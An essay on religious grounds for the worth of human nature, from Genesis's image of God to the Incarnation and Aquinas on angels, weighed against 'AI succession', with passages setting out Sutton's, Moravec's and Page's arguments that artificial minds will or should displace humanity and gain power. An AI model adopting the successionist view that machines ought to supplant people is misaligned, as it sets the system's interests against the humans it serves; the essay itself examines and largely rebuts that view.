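# Religious grounds for the special worth of human nature, and the case against AI succession

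## What AI succession is and what a religious case against it must show

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the main bearers of intelligence and value. Successionists accept or welcome this outcome. They are few, but they include some eminent computer scientists, and they often treat preferring human beings to machines as a prejudice. Religious traditions offer reasons for valuing human beings as such. Jews and Christians hold that God made humans in his own image. Christians add that God took on human nature in Jesus. Natural-law philosophers argue from a rational nature that all humans share, and many believers say simply that God loves human beings. Whether any of these reasons counts against AI succession depends on exactly what it establishes, and people on both sides tend to confuse several different conclusions.

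### The case for succession

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is an early and influential statement of the idea. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's own artificial offspring would usurp its place. He argued that human beings pass on culture as well as genes, through example, language, books and lately computers, and that culture changes much faster than genes do. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it. Moravec wrote that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, because culture will then no longer need those bodies.

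In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec described what this would mean for people. Some time after 2050, robots could do every essential task, including running companies and doing research. Industry would move into the solar system, and humans would stay on Earth, on what he called a nature preserve "subsidized from space". The machines would be "the children of our minds". Anyone who found life on the preserve pointless could have a robot surgeon copy their brain into a computer, layer by layer, removing the tissue as it went. Moravec left open whether the result would be a successor to humanity or humanity in a new form.

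People still argue over that ambiguity. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of all such projects, complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionist" covers only those who would hand the world to newly built machines. It leaves out technologists who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds, though Torres thinks they too would leave no room for ordinary humans. Some of these technologists say that enhanced and unenhanced people could live side by side. Torres finds this implausible because the enhanced would have no use for the rest and would want the resources. That prediction about how posthumans would behave is contestable, but it rests on a sound distinction between building a new kind of mind and giving up humanity's place to it.

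The fullest recent case for AI succession comes from Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward. In July 2023 he gave a keynote titled "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton had argued along similar lines at a University of Toronto conference about two weeks earlier. He said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but thought some AIs might be better regarded as citizens, and eventually as "successors".

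Sutton set out the reasoning step by step in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is "inevitable". Even if every step holds, his argument is about who will have power and does not show that anyone should be glad of the result. His separate reasons for welcoming it are that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and that, from the point of view of the universe, the arrival of designed minds would be a fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. He says people may choose to regard the machines as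 offspring and take pride in them, and should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first. He also wants any change to be voluntary. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

Patel accepted all four steps and still objected. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be content to hand power to a coming generation of Nazis because they were kin. Calling the machines our children doesn't show whether their rule would be good. Sutton answered that most people already have little say over the world's future, and that he thinks the present state of things is bad enough that he is open to change.

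The dispute became famous outside the field through a private quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk told the jury that Page had once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life-forms, and that OpenAI exists because of that remark, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In an earlier version of the story, printed by Fortune (2023), Musk answered Page by asking what team he was on. Accounts differ on the year of the argument. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, while New York Times reporters put it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*.

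So the exact words deserve some caution, particularly as Musk had a stake in a lawsuit when he last repeated them. There is other evidence for Page's general view. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0*, recalls Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to hold digital minds back. A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* retells that argument and describes indifference to humanity's displacement as a niche position with influential believers.

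Musk himself may have moved towards this view. On October 5, 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, then hands over to the main system). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that critics read this as an endorsement of replacement, but a single sentence on social media is weak evidence of his considered view.

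### The charge of speciesism

Page's insult comes from the debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it widely known with *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both modelled it on racism and sexism. A racist gives less weight to someone's pain because of that person's race, and a sexist does the same because of sex, although neither trait has any bearing on how much the pain hurts or how much it matters. Singer argued that species is one more trait of this sort. Similar interests should count equally, whoever has them. (This does not mean identical treatment. A pig has an interest in not suffering and none in voting.)

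Speciesism, then, is giving a being more moral weight *merely* because it belongs to one's own species. Someone who favours humans for a further reason is not a speciesist in this sense, even if the reason is bad, as long as it would still count if it applied to another species.

Singer's principle protects interests, and he thinks that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has any. A machine that feels nothing has no interests to neglect, however clever it is, so Page's accusation against people who prefer humans to machines needs the extra premise that digital minds will have experiences. Moravec did assert something like this. He thought he saw the beginnings of awareness in robots' internal models of the world, and expected it to grow into consciousness comparable with that of humans. Sutton's four steps do not mention consciousness.

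The other change is worse for defenders of humanity. In the argument about animals, they could point to reason, language and moral responsibility, which most humans have and most animals lack. Singer replied that some humans lack them too. The same defence may backfire against machines, because if reasoning gives humans their standing, a machine that reasons better has at least as good a claim to it. A defender of human priority therefore needs a ground that a machine could not acquire by becoming more intelligent.

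That is one reason religion comes into a dispute among engineers. David Shapiro, a commentator who used to believe in succession, grants in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that nothing is physically special about humans unless one believes in something like souls. This may be right about physics, but it is too hasty as a claim about ethics, because a thing can matter morally without being physically unusual (pain is extremely common), and because the soul is only one of the grounds that religious writers propose. Still, many technologists see the same two alternatives, that either humans have something like souls or nothing about them is special.

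### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about succession runs these together:

- Every human being has great worth.
- Only human beings have that worth.
- Artificial minds ought not to replace humanity.

Believing that every human being has great worth does not commit anyone to either of the others. Suppose every villager on an island has great worth, and settlers arrive who have just as much. The villagers lose nothing, but it is no longer true that only villagers matter. Then the villagers, under no pressure from anyone, have no children. The settlers nurse them well in old age, and a century later only settlers live on the island. Something bad may have happened, perhaps the death of a language or of a way of life that somebody should have kept going. But nobody harmed or despised any villager, and "every villager has great worth" does not by itself explain what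 went wrong. In this analogy, the villagers stand for humanity and the settlers for machines.

The same gap appears in an argument about total value, which *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, calls the temptation of replacement. Suppose a human life has a value of 100 and uses ten units of resources, while a contented digital mind has a value of 30 and uses one unit. The resources that support one human could then support ten digital minds, with a total value of 300. The numbers are invented, but if only the total matters, replacing humans is better whenever digital minds yield more value per unit of resources. This is true even if each human life has great value and is worth more than any single digital mind. The paper connects this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living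 would be better than a smaller population of very good ones.

Anyone who wants to resist this case for succession has to reject adding up value across minds, or else show that digital minds have no value to add. *Eigenism* rejects the addition and argues that well-being carries moral weight through connection. New minds come to matter as they become part of a community, and large numbers of interchangeable agents would not make up for the loss of the people already in it. This argument opposes rapid replacement while still allowing machines to count morally, so opposition to succession does not require the belief that only humans have worth.

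The belief that only humans have great worth does not quite justify a prohibition on AI succession either. If the belief is true, a universe of machines would contain nothing of great worth, and most people would call that a terrible loss. But a prohibition also requires the claim that beings with such worth ought to go on existing, not just that people must treat them well while they do. This is a small and plausible addition, but a person can think every child precious without thinking that anyone has a duty to have children.

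Page, as Musk and Tegmark report him, attacks the idea that only humans matter, while Sutton attacks the idea that humans are entitled to keep their place. Both can accept that each human being has great worth, so a religious argument for the dignity of every person, even if correct, may not refute either position.

### Four questions for any proposed ground

A ground is a feature or fact that is supposed to give human beings special standing. Four questions help determine how much a given ground can establish.

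1. **What is it, and why does it matter morally?** It is not enough to find something that humans have and machines lack. Humans have earlobes.
2. **Does every human have it?** The hard cases are infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. A ground that leaves them out protects humanity by abandoning some of its members.
3. **Would a machine lack it, and necessarily or only at present?** In 1991 Moravec put the computers that controlled the best robots at about the level of an insect's nervous system. Anyone who had rested human worth on what machines of that year could not do would have needed a new argument before long.
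4. **Does it forbid succession even if a machine has it?** If the answer is no, the case against succession lasts only as long as machines lack the ground. If the answer is yes, the ground must supply some reason for humanity to continue that does not depend on the machines being worth less, and that would hold even for a peaceful replacement, in which nobody kills or coerces anyone.

A candidate that satisfies one of these questions may fail another, as two simple non-religious examples show. Every infant has a human genome, and a silicon machine lacks one by definition. But it is hard to say why a particular sequence of DNA should matter morally, and this is where the charge of speciesism applies. It is easier to see why intelligence might matter, since plans, friendships and moral choices all depend on it to some degree. Yet infants have little of it, machines may come to have more of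 it than any adult, and a person who bases human worth on intelligence alone has no obvious reason to object if such machines take over.

Religious grounds attract people partly because they seem to avoid this problem. If God loves every human being, then that love includes every infant and does not vary with ability, and it is easy to see why it would matter. But the claim that God loves human beings leaves the questions about machines open, because God might love machines too.

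### Arbitrary reasons and unproven ones

A secular reader may think this is all irrelevant, because nobody has shown that God exists, let alone what God loves. That objection is serious, but it is different from Page's.

An employer who rejects an applicant because she was born on a Tuesday has an arbitrary reason. Her birthday is easy to check, but it has nothing to do with the job, and more evidence about it wouldn't make the reason any better. If another employer rejects her because he believes she stole from her last firm, his reason is unproven rather than arbitrary. A theft would matter to the job, but he may be wrong that she stole, and evidence could help show whether she did.

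Critics who make the charge of speciesism claim that favoring humans is arbitrary because being human is as morally irrelevant as being born on a Tuesday. The charge is strong against someone who appeals only to the human genome. It is much weaker, as it stands, against someone who holds that God made human beings for a special relationship with himself, because that would matter a great deal if it were true. The critic can still reply that this belief is false, that nobody has good evidence for it, or that it would not exclude machines. Each reply needs its own argument, which comparing speciesism to racism does not supply.

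However, escaping the charge of arbitrariness achieves little on its own, because prejudiced people can also offer unproven reasons. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that a curse in Genesis had marked out Africans for servitude, which would have mattered if it were true. A ground that favours the people who put it forward needs closer checking. And even a believer with excellent private reasons will not persuade Sutton by citing a revelation that Sutton does not accept.

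The distinction applies to successionists as well. Sutton's claim that designed minds are the next great stage of the universe may be correct as a forecast, but coming later does not make a thing better. He still needs to give a reason to think that this stage would be an improvement.

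## The image of God in Genesis and three readings of it

The belief that God made human beings in his own image rests on three short passages in the early chapters of Genesis. The phrase appears nowhere else in the Hebrew Bible, and the passages don't explain it. Later readers have interpreted it in three main ways. On the substantive reading, the image is a capacity humans have; on the functional reading, it is a task God has given them; and on the relational reading, it is a relationship they stand in. Whether a machine could bear the image depends a good deal on which reading is right.

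### The three passages

James Barr goes through the texts in *The Image of God and Natural Theology*. In Genesis 1:26–28, after making the animals, God says "Let us make man in our image, like our likeness". (The Hebrew word for "man" here means humanity.) He creates humans male and female, blesses them, tells them to multiply and gives them dominion over the animals. In Genesis 5:1–3, a genealogy begins with God making man in his likeness. Adam then fathers a son, Seth, "in his likeness, like his image", with the same two nouns in reverse order. In Genesis 9:6, after the Flood, God allows people to kill animals for food but forbids them to kill one another, "for in the image of God he made man".

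The image separates humans from animals, since people may eat animals but may not murder humans. Humans still have it after Adam and Eve's disobedience and after the Flood, because otherwise the ban on homicide would have no basis. The ban also has no exception for victims who are weak or foolish.

But none of this shows what the image is. Barr, a biblical scholar, doubts that the Genesis writer had anything definite in mind. He thinks the writer wanted to claim that something in the world has a special relation to God, but that being more exact would have been risky at a time when the prophet behind Isaiah 40 was denying that anything could compare with God.

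Later interpreters were less cautious. *The Image of God in Man* (Clines, 1967) lists some of their proposals: Ambrose took the image to be the soul, Athanasius took it to be rationality, and the Protestant Reformers took it to be the moral uprightness that Adam lost. Before adding his own explanation, the theologian Karl Barth joked, as Clines notes, that one could discuss which was the most beautiful or the most serious, but not which was the correct interpretation of Genesis.

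### Kings and statues

The Hebrew word for "image", *tselem*, can also mean an idol. *The Liberating Image?* (Middleton, 1994) mentions a ninth-century BC statue from Tell Fekheriyeh in Syria, whose inscription in Assyrian and Aramaic refers to the statue with words closely related to the Genesis words for "image" and "likeness". People in the ancient Near East believed that a god was present on earth in his statue. Egyptians and Mesopotamians also called certain kings the image of a god, such as Re or Marduk, and believed that the god ruled through the king. Egyptians regarded the pharaoh as a son of the gods by birth, while Mesopotamians regarded their king as an adopted son.

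J. Richard Middleton, an Old Testament scholar, thinks Genesis 1 extends this royal title to everyone. He dates the final text to the sixth century BC, when many Jews were in exile in Babylon. In the Babylonian creation story, the *Enuma Elish*, the gods execute a rebel god and make human beings from his blood to do the hard work that the lesser gods dislike. The title of a god's image was open to a Babylonian king but not to a laborer. If Middleton is right, an exile who learned that God had made all men and women in his image would have understood this as a political claim as well as a religious one.

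The evidence for this background is good but fairly thin. By Middleton's own count, only about half a dozen surviving Mesopotamian texts call a king the image of a god. There are more Egyptian examples, but most come from around the sixteenth century BC, long before the exile.

Craftsmen carved the statues, and priests then performed a ritual, the "washing" or "opening" of the mouth, which they believed brought the statue to life. Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, sees an echo of this ritual in Genesis 2, where God shapes a man from dust and breathes life into him. It is therefore hard to argue from Genesis that a machine could not bear God's image because it is built out of lifeless matter, since Adam was too. Adam differs from an idol because God made him, whereas people make idols for themselves, and the biblical prophets mock those idols as powerless.

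### The image as a capacity

For most of Christian history, theologians located the image of God in the mind. Barr suggests that this came easily because readers knew the image set humans apart from animals. Animals are often stronger and faster than humans, who dominate them through technology, which depends on thought and language. Ben Sira, a Jewish wisdom book from well before the Christian era, already moves directly from God's image to the understanding and knowledge that God gives people. This reading explains how humans differ from animals, but not how they differ from a machine that reasons.

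Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, gave the most famous version early in the fifth century. In *On the Trinity* (Book XIV), he looks for something in the human mind that resembles the Christian God, who is three persons and one being. He finds that the mind remembers, understands and loves itself (he also calls this love "will"). It always does so, even when its attention is elsewhere, much as a skilled musician arguing about geometry still remembers, understands and loves music.

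Augustine writes that the mind is God's image because it can remember, understand and love the God who made it, and he does not think self-knowledge alone is enough. This explains why the image should matter morally, since a creature that can know and love God is capable of the greatest good there is.

Some later teachers simplified Augustine's idea of the image. Edmund Hill complains in *St Augustine on the Trinity—V* that a 1958 catechism still presented memory, understanding and will as three "powers" of the soul, a distortion he traces to the twelfth century. In *St Augustine on the Trinity—VI*, Hill takes Augustine's image to consist in the mind's acts of remembering, understanding and willing itself. On this account, a computer would not bear the image merely because it stores a lot of data and solves problems. "Memory" here includes the mind's presence to itself, so a machine would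 need to have a self and be aware of it, and then be able to love God.

Nobody has shown that a machine can do this, but if one could, nothing about the three acts would exclude it. Augustine would probably answer that the acts require a rational soul and that a machine has none. He may be right, but then the machine is excluded because it lacks a soul, and the acts are only evidence of one. People infer that their neighbours have minds from what the neighbours say and do. If a machine showed all the same signs, someone who denied that it had a soul would need a further reason.

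Infants pose the opposite difficulty, since they are human but show little sign of reason. Augustine knew this, and noticed that babies are wholly absorbed in what they see and hear. He suggests that a baby's mind may know itself without being able to think about itself, but he doesn't pursue the question because babies can't be asked. More generally, he answers that the human soul is always rational, whether the reason in it is "torpid", small or great. The image remains in the soul even when it is so worn out that almost nothing of it shows.

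This protects infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, but only by replacing the requirement to display the capacity with a requirement to have the kind of soul that belongs to human beings. Natural-law philosophers make a similar move when they appeal to a rational nature. A strict capacity reading, which Augustine does not hold, would easily exclude today's machines, but it would also exclude some humans and would include any machine that engineers built with the capacity.

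### The image as a task or an office

Genesis 1 fits better with the idea that the image is a royal role. As soon as God mentions the image, he mentions ruling over the animals. Middleton adds that God himself acts like a king in this chapter, since he creates by decree and seems to be addressing a heavenly court when he says "let us". Middleton concludes that the image is "the royal function or office of human beings", who act as God's agents on earth.

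Saadya Gaon, a Jewish commentator, held a version of this view in the tenth century. Among Old Testament scholars it spread after work by H. Holzinger in 1898 and Johannes Hehn in 1915, and by 1994 Middleton described a virtual consensus. In *Further Thoughts on the Imago Dei*, Middleton (2014) explains that he wrote *The Liberating Image* (2005) to bring the view to the attention of theologians.

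Critics worry that the idea of human rule gives people a licence to exploit the earth. Middleton replies that God is the model for human rule, and that in Genesis 1 God creates without violence and shares his power with his creatures. He also thinks that "subdue" meant little more than farming, keeping animals and practising crafts. In Genesis 4, ordinary humans build a city, herd livestock, invent musical instruments and work metal, all of which Israel's neighbours usually credited to gods or kings.

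Barr raises a more serious objection, that the view fits the other two passages badly or not at all. When Adam has a son in his own image, the natural meaning is that Seth looked like his father, and it would be odd to say that Seth had his father's job. Barr thinks this verse strongly supports a view that most theologians find embarrassing, that humans have the same physical shape as God. If the image were only a matter of shape, a human-shaped robot would have a reasonable claim to it. The ban on homicide is less of a problem for Middleton than Barr suggests, since killing a king's representative is an offence against the king.

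Whether a machine could bear the image depends on how one reads Middleton's ambiguous phrase "function or office". A function is something one performs. Middleton says in *Two New Books on the Imago Dei* that the functional view emphasises human action rather than the faculties that people supposedly share with God. If the image is the work of looking after the earth and building a civilisation, then robots of the kind Moravec predicted might do it better, since humans could have looked after the earth better than they have, while a newborn baby does none of this work.

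An office is different because a person can hold it without being able to perform its duties. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was not yet nine months old. Other people governed for him, but their greater competence did not make any of them king. If the image is an office, every human can hold it from birth, including those who will never be able to perform its duties, and a machine does not acquire it by being more competent.

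This version also gives some reason to reject a voluntary handover. Someone who holds an office may hire help, but usually cannot give the office away without the consent of whoever appointed them. If God put humans in charge of the earth, it is not obvious that they may hand that role to AI.

But reading the image as an office does not show that God could never appoint a machine. On Middleton's own account, the title of God's image once belonged to a few kings, and Genesis extended it to all humans. Someone who finds that extension inspiring can hardly argue that the title by nature cannot be extended. They can say only that, as far as anyone knows, God has not extended it further.

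### The image as a relationship

Karl Barth (1886–1968), a Swiss Protestant theologian, gave the relational reading its most influential form in his *Church Dogmatics*. According to Clines, Barth starts from two clues in Genesis 1. One is the plural in "Let us make", which Barth takes to mean that there is something like a conversation within God, between an "I" and a "Thou". The other is that "male and female he created them" comes right after "in the image of God he created him". Barth treats the phrase about male and female as the definition of the image.

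Barth argues that the relation between man and woman corresponds to the relation between "I" and "Thou" within God. He calls this an *analogia relationis*, an analogy of relation. The likeness is between the two relations, so a human being does not resemble God as a portrait resembles its sitter. Barth then extends the idea to the relationship between humans and God. A human being is someone whom God addresses as "Thou" and who must answer for himself as "I".

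On this view, nobody can lose the image by sinning, because it was never a quality that people possessed. In the passages quoted in Goroncy (2006), *Barth–Brunner Revisited 4*, Barth insists that the image survives the fall. First Things' *A Note on Karl Barth, Celibacy, and the 'Image of God'* points out that Barth also counts single, widowed and divorced people as bearers of the image, since everyone stands in some relation to the opposite sex.

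Barr thinks Barth's exegesis is terrible, because a phrase that follows another may add something new or describe what happened next rather than define it. Barr also notes that animals are male and female too, although the image is supposed to set humans apart from them, and that the Seth passage and the ban on homicide make no sense if "image" means the relation between the sexes. These objections seem decisive against defining the image as sexual difference. Taken literally, that definition would exclude machines, which have no sex, but it would also include animals such as pigs.

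The broader idea, that God addresses human beings and they answer, does not depend on that definition, but it is ambiguous in a similar way to "function or office". Middleton describes Barth as holding that humans have the *ability* to be addressed by God and to respond. F. Horst, an Old Testament scholar whom Clines discusses, went further and wrote that man is the image of God "in so far as" he hears God's word, prays and obeys. Babies, people with advanced dementia and atheists do not meet this condition. A language model can already write a fluent prayer, which is not the same as praying, but a machine that could really pray would meet Horst's condition better than many people do.

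It would be safer to say that God addresses every human being, whether or not that person can reply, as parents talk to babies long before the babies understand. This account includes everyone because it depends only on God. For the same reason, it does not exclude machines. No fact about human beings rules out that God might address something else too, without ceasing to address them.

### Kilner and the image as a standing before God

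John Kilner, a bioethicist, thinks all three readings are wrong to equate the image with particular things about people. In *Dignity and Destiny* (2015), he rejects the usual candidates of reason, righteousness, rulership and relationship. According to Heidelberger's (2017) review of the book, Kilner holds that being in God's image means having a special connection with God and being meant to reflect him. The connection is the basis of human dignity, and everyone has it simply because God created them in his image. The reflection is a destiny in that God intends people to show qualities like his own, such as love or wisdom, but their worth does not depend on how well they do so.

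Kilner makes a moral argument and a textual one against the view that the image consists of attributes. The moral argument is that, on this view, people who have less of those attributes have a damaged image. DTS Voice's *Dignity and Destiny* quotes his next step, that "a more-damaged image is not worth as much as a less-damaged image". He thinks Christians have reasoned this way to justify oppressing people they considered less rational or less righteous.

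This is a good reason to be careful, but not evidence about what the author of Genesis meant, since a doctrine can be true and still be easy to abuse. The textual argument is stronger. Kilner maintains that nobody in the Bible says humans have lost or damaged the image, and Barr, who has quite different concerns, agrees. A reading on which the image comes in degrees therefore needs support from somewhere else.

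Kilner's view deals better than the others with a machine that seems to have every admirable quality. Suppose a future system is wiser, kinder and more patient than any human. A capacity reading would seem to give it a strong claim to the image, but Kilner's view would not, because it does not base dignity on showing good qualities. For the same reason, a person in a coma, who shows few such qualities, loses no dignity.

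The weakness of Kilner's view is that he says very little about what the special connection is, beyond that God created humans in his image. If someone asks why a machine could not have the same connection, Kilner cannot point to an ability the machine lacks, because he has argued that abilities are irrelevant.

### Including every human and excluding every machine

Other readings share this problem with Kilner's. Whatever ability someone proposes, some human beings lack it. A reading that is sure to cover every human therefore has to make the image independent of ability, and the simplest way to do this is to say that God confers it. But then no examination of a machine can show that it lacks the image, just as no examination of a child can show whether the neighbours have adopted her, because that depends on what the neighbours have decided.

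Believers think that Genesis records such a decision about human beings, but it is much less clear that it records one about everything else. The author was contrasting humans with animals and had no reason to consider thinking machines, so his silence is weak evidence of a decision about them. Some theologians have also held that humans are not the only creatures like God. According to Bible Study Tools' *The Divine Likeness in Man*, Franz Delitzsch held that angels are in God's likeness too.

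The story of Seth offers a possible solution. A note in Bible Gateway cites it as evidence that the image passes to every human being. If people receive the image by descent from Adam, then every infant has it and a machine does not. Successionists call machines our children, but nobody begets a machine as Adam begot Seth.

This is the best attempt to get both results from the text, but it has two weaknesses. First, Seth is in *Adam's* image in the verse, and the reader has to infer that he is also in God's. Barr notes that one could use the same verse to argue that Seth inherited only a fallen image. Second, even if humans receive the image by birth, there may be other ways to receive it, since Adam himself had no parents.

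Descent, too, matters here only if God chose a family and descent shows who belongs to it. By itself, being descended from someone is no better a reason for special treatment than having a particular genome. If God did choose a family, the question is again whether he might choose anyone else.

None of this gives a successionist reason to think that machines do bear the image. On a strict capacity reading, an engineer could in principle build something that bears it, and a cleverer machine might bear it more fully than its makers. A believer who instead takes the image to be a standing that God confers can consistently deny that a machine gains it by outperforming people, but cannot prove from Genesis that no machine will ever receive it.

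## The Incarnation and why it is held to set human nature apart

Christians have another reason for valuing humanity, based on an event rather than the wording of Genesis. They believe that God the Son, one of the three persons of the Trinity, became a human being, Jesus of Nazareth, without ceasing to be God. The Vatican appeals to this doctrine, called the Incarnation, in its recent documents on AI. If it is true, God has taken on human nature and, as far as Christians know, no other. The implications for other people depend on details that bishops disputed in the fourth and fifth centuries.

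### Repair instead of replacement

In *Incarnation of the Word*, Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, presents the Incarnation as God's solution to a dilemma. God had warned the first humans that they would die if they disobeyed him. They disobeyed, and the human race began to waste away. If God cancelled the penalty, his word would be false, but if he let it run its course, rational creatures made in his image would sink back towards nothing. Athanasius thinks it would have been better never to make them than to make them and neglect them.

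Athanasius explains why God did not put humanity right with a bare command, as he had created the world. A command was enough when nothing existed yet, he says, but once human beings existed they needed a cure. Replacing them with something better would not have cured them, just as a doctor who lets a patient die and then produces a healthier person has not cured the patient. So the Son took a human body, died in it and rose again.

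In this story humanity had already failed by God's own standards, and God had unlimited power to replace it with something better, but he repaired it instead. He also did not choose humans for being impressive. Athanasius imagines critics asking why God did not appear in some nobler part of creation, such as the sun, the stars or fire. He answers that God came to heal, not to put on a display, and that only humans had gone astray.

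### A complete human nature

The next dispute was over how much of human nature the Son took on. Apollinarius, a bishop in Syria, apparently taught that Jesus had a human body and soul but no human mind, because God took the mind's place. In his *Letters (Division I)*, Gregory of Nazianzus, a bishop in what is now Turkey, replied with a famous rule: "that which He has not assumed He has not healed", where "assumed" means taken on as His own. He argued that the mind needed healing most, because Adam's mind had received God's command and broken it. Leaving it out would be like treating a man's injured foot and ignoring the injured eye that caused the accident.

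Gregory adds that if Jesus had a soul but no human mind, his soul would be that of a horse or an ox. God would then have saved animals of that sort, and Gregory would have been boasting of "an honour which had been bestowed upon another". He assumes that the union honours a whole kind of creature, and only the kind that God joined.

Gregory rejects a Christ who is, in effect, a vastly superior mind operating a human body. He denies that this would be a human being. The mind, however good, would not be human, and human minds were what needed healing.

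In 451 a council of bishops at Chalcedon, near Constantinople, agreed on the wording that most churches still use to describe Jesus. According to *The Chalcedonian Definition*, he is one person in two natures. A person is *who* someone is and a nature is *what* something is, so Jesus is one person, God the Son, who is both God and man. He is "consubstantial with us as touching his manhood", meaning that he has the same human nature as everyone else, though without sin. Neither nature absorbs or alters the other. In the text that Ligonier (2021) prints, the bishops also condemn anyone who imagines that what he took from us was "of a heavenly or any other essence". The Coptic, Armenian and other Oriental Orthodox churches rejected the description of Jesus as having two natures, but they also hold that he was fully human.

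### From one man to all of humanity

These decisions are about Jesus. To reach a conclusion about humankind, a Christian can argue as follows:

1. Jesus has the same kind of nature as every other human being.
2. God the Son joined that nature to himself so closely that he is himself a human being.
3. A thing becomes better by being joined to something better, so this union honours human nature.
4. The union never ends.
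5. Human nature therefore has a permanent place with God, whatever else he has made or will make.

The first two steps come from Chalcedon. The third rests on a principle from Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Italian theologian, who writes in *Of God and His Creatures* that everything "is better for being united to what is more excellent than itself". The fourth comes from Gregory, who condemns anyone who claims that Christ "has now put off His holy flesh" and insists that Christ will return with his body.

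The conclusion needs further argument, because the union might honour only Jesus rather than human beings in general. Aquinas draws this distinction in *Whether God always loves more the better things*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He says that God loves Christ's human nature more than all the angels, chiefly because of its union with God, but that an angel is still better than a man in natural condition.

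Athanasius compares the Incarnation to a great king moving into one house in a large city. The whole city gains honour, and bandits leave it alone, because the other houses belong to the same city. Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury around 1100, makes a similar connection through kinship in *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"). He holds that a man with the same nature but of a different race could not have restored humanity. By "race" he means the family descended from Adam, so a perfect man whom God had created separately would not have been enough.

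Kinship explains how the honour could reach people who did nothing to earn it. When a prince marries a commoner, her brothers become his in-laws, whatever their merits. Likewise, a newborn baby is as much a relative of Jesus as Aquinas was. Descent from Adam matters only if God chose that family, and the Incarnation gives Christians a reason to think he did, since he joined it.

The permanence of the Incarnation also matters, because without it the Incarnation might have been only a visit. After the resurrection, God had finished the work that Athanasius says he took a body to do, but he kept the body. So Christians who follow Gregory cannot think of human nature as a "biological bootloader", in Musk's phrase.

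But a permanent place with God does not guarantee humanity a permanent place on earth. If the last human on earth died peacefully, human nature would still exist in the risen Jesus, and Christians expect God to raise the rest of the dead as well. So a Christian can reject the idea that humanity was only a stage on the way to something better without knowing how long humans will survive on earth.

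A transhumanist might object that Christians want to leave human nature behind too, since Athanasius says in a much-quoted line that Christ "was made man that we might be made God". Athanasius is describing people who inherit immortality and come to know God the Father. Chalcedon gives a reason to think that such people stay human. In Jesus, human nature is as close to God as it could possibly be, yet it keeps its own properties. This counts against the belief that human nature is an obstacle to the best kind of life. It does not rule out enhancement in general, because it allows a good deal of change, including bodies that no longer die.

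### Minds greater than human ones

Christians have long believed in minds superior to their own. Aquinas thought that angels have no bodies and understand things immediately, by intuition, while humans have to gather evidence through their senses and reason towards conclusions that may be wrong. In *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man*, he asks whether angels are more in God's image than humans are. He answers that, absolutely speaking, they are, because the image consists chiefly in having an intellect and angels have better ones.

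Aquinas finds some respects in which humans are more like God. One human being comes from another, as God the Son comes from God the Father, and the soul is present in every part of the body, as God is present throughout the world. But he says these likenesses count only in a being that already has an intellect, since otherwise animals would bear the image too.

Not all theologians rated angels so highly. In *The King Visits Earth* (1996), a condensed translation of his book, Athanasius says that angels could not have renewed God's image in humanity because "they are not the images of God". That would make things easier for a defender of humanity. Aquinas is more useful as a test, because he grants the superior minds nearly everything that a successionist could ask for. (Whether a being's worth should depend on its resemblance to God at all is a separate question.)

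Yet God became a man and not an angel. According to the New Testament letter to the Hebrews (2:16), he took hold of Abraham's descendants and not of angels. In *Whether human nature was more assumable by the Son of God*, Aquinas argues that human nature was suitable because of its dignity and its need. Human beings are rational and so can know and love God, which animals and stones cannot do, but they had fallen into sin and needed restoration.

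Angels have the dignity but not the need, because the good ones have nothing to repair and the ones who sinned can't be repaired. An angel sees everything relevant when it chooses, so it never changes its mind. Aquinas compares God to the master of a house who gives a costly delicacy to a servant instead of his own healthy son because the servant is sick, not because he outranks the son.

In Aquinas's universe, humans have always lived alongside beings with far better minds, and those beings have never been entitled to take humanity's place. So a being's greater intelligence does not imply that it ought to take over, and one can hold this without claiming that humans are the most intelligent creatures, or even the most godlike.

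Aquinas also denies that beings with better minds have a higher final end. In *Of God and His Creatures*, he writes that angels are higher than humans by nature but have the same end, because both find their happiness in God. He even expects some humans to become nobler than some angels.

In Christian tradition the devil is a fallen angel with an angel's intellect, so great intelligence is compatible with great wickedness. Calling machines more intelligent than us, or calling them our children, therefore does not show that their rule would be good.

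The comparison between angels and machines has limits. Unlike machines, angels do not need land, electricity or metal, so humans lose nothing by sharing a universe with them. Aquinas's angels also show only that superior intelligence is not enough to justify replacing humans, and somebody might still propose another justification.

### Humans as replacements for angels

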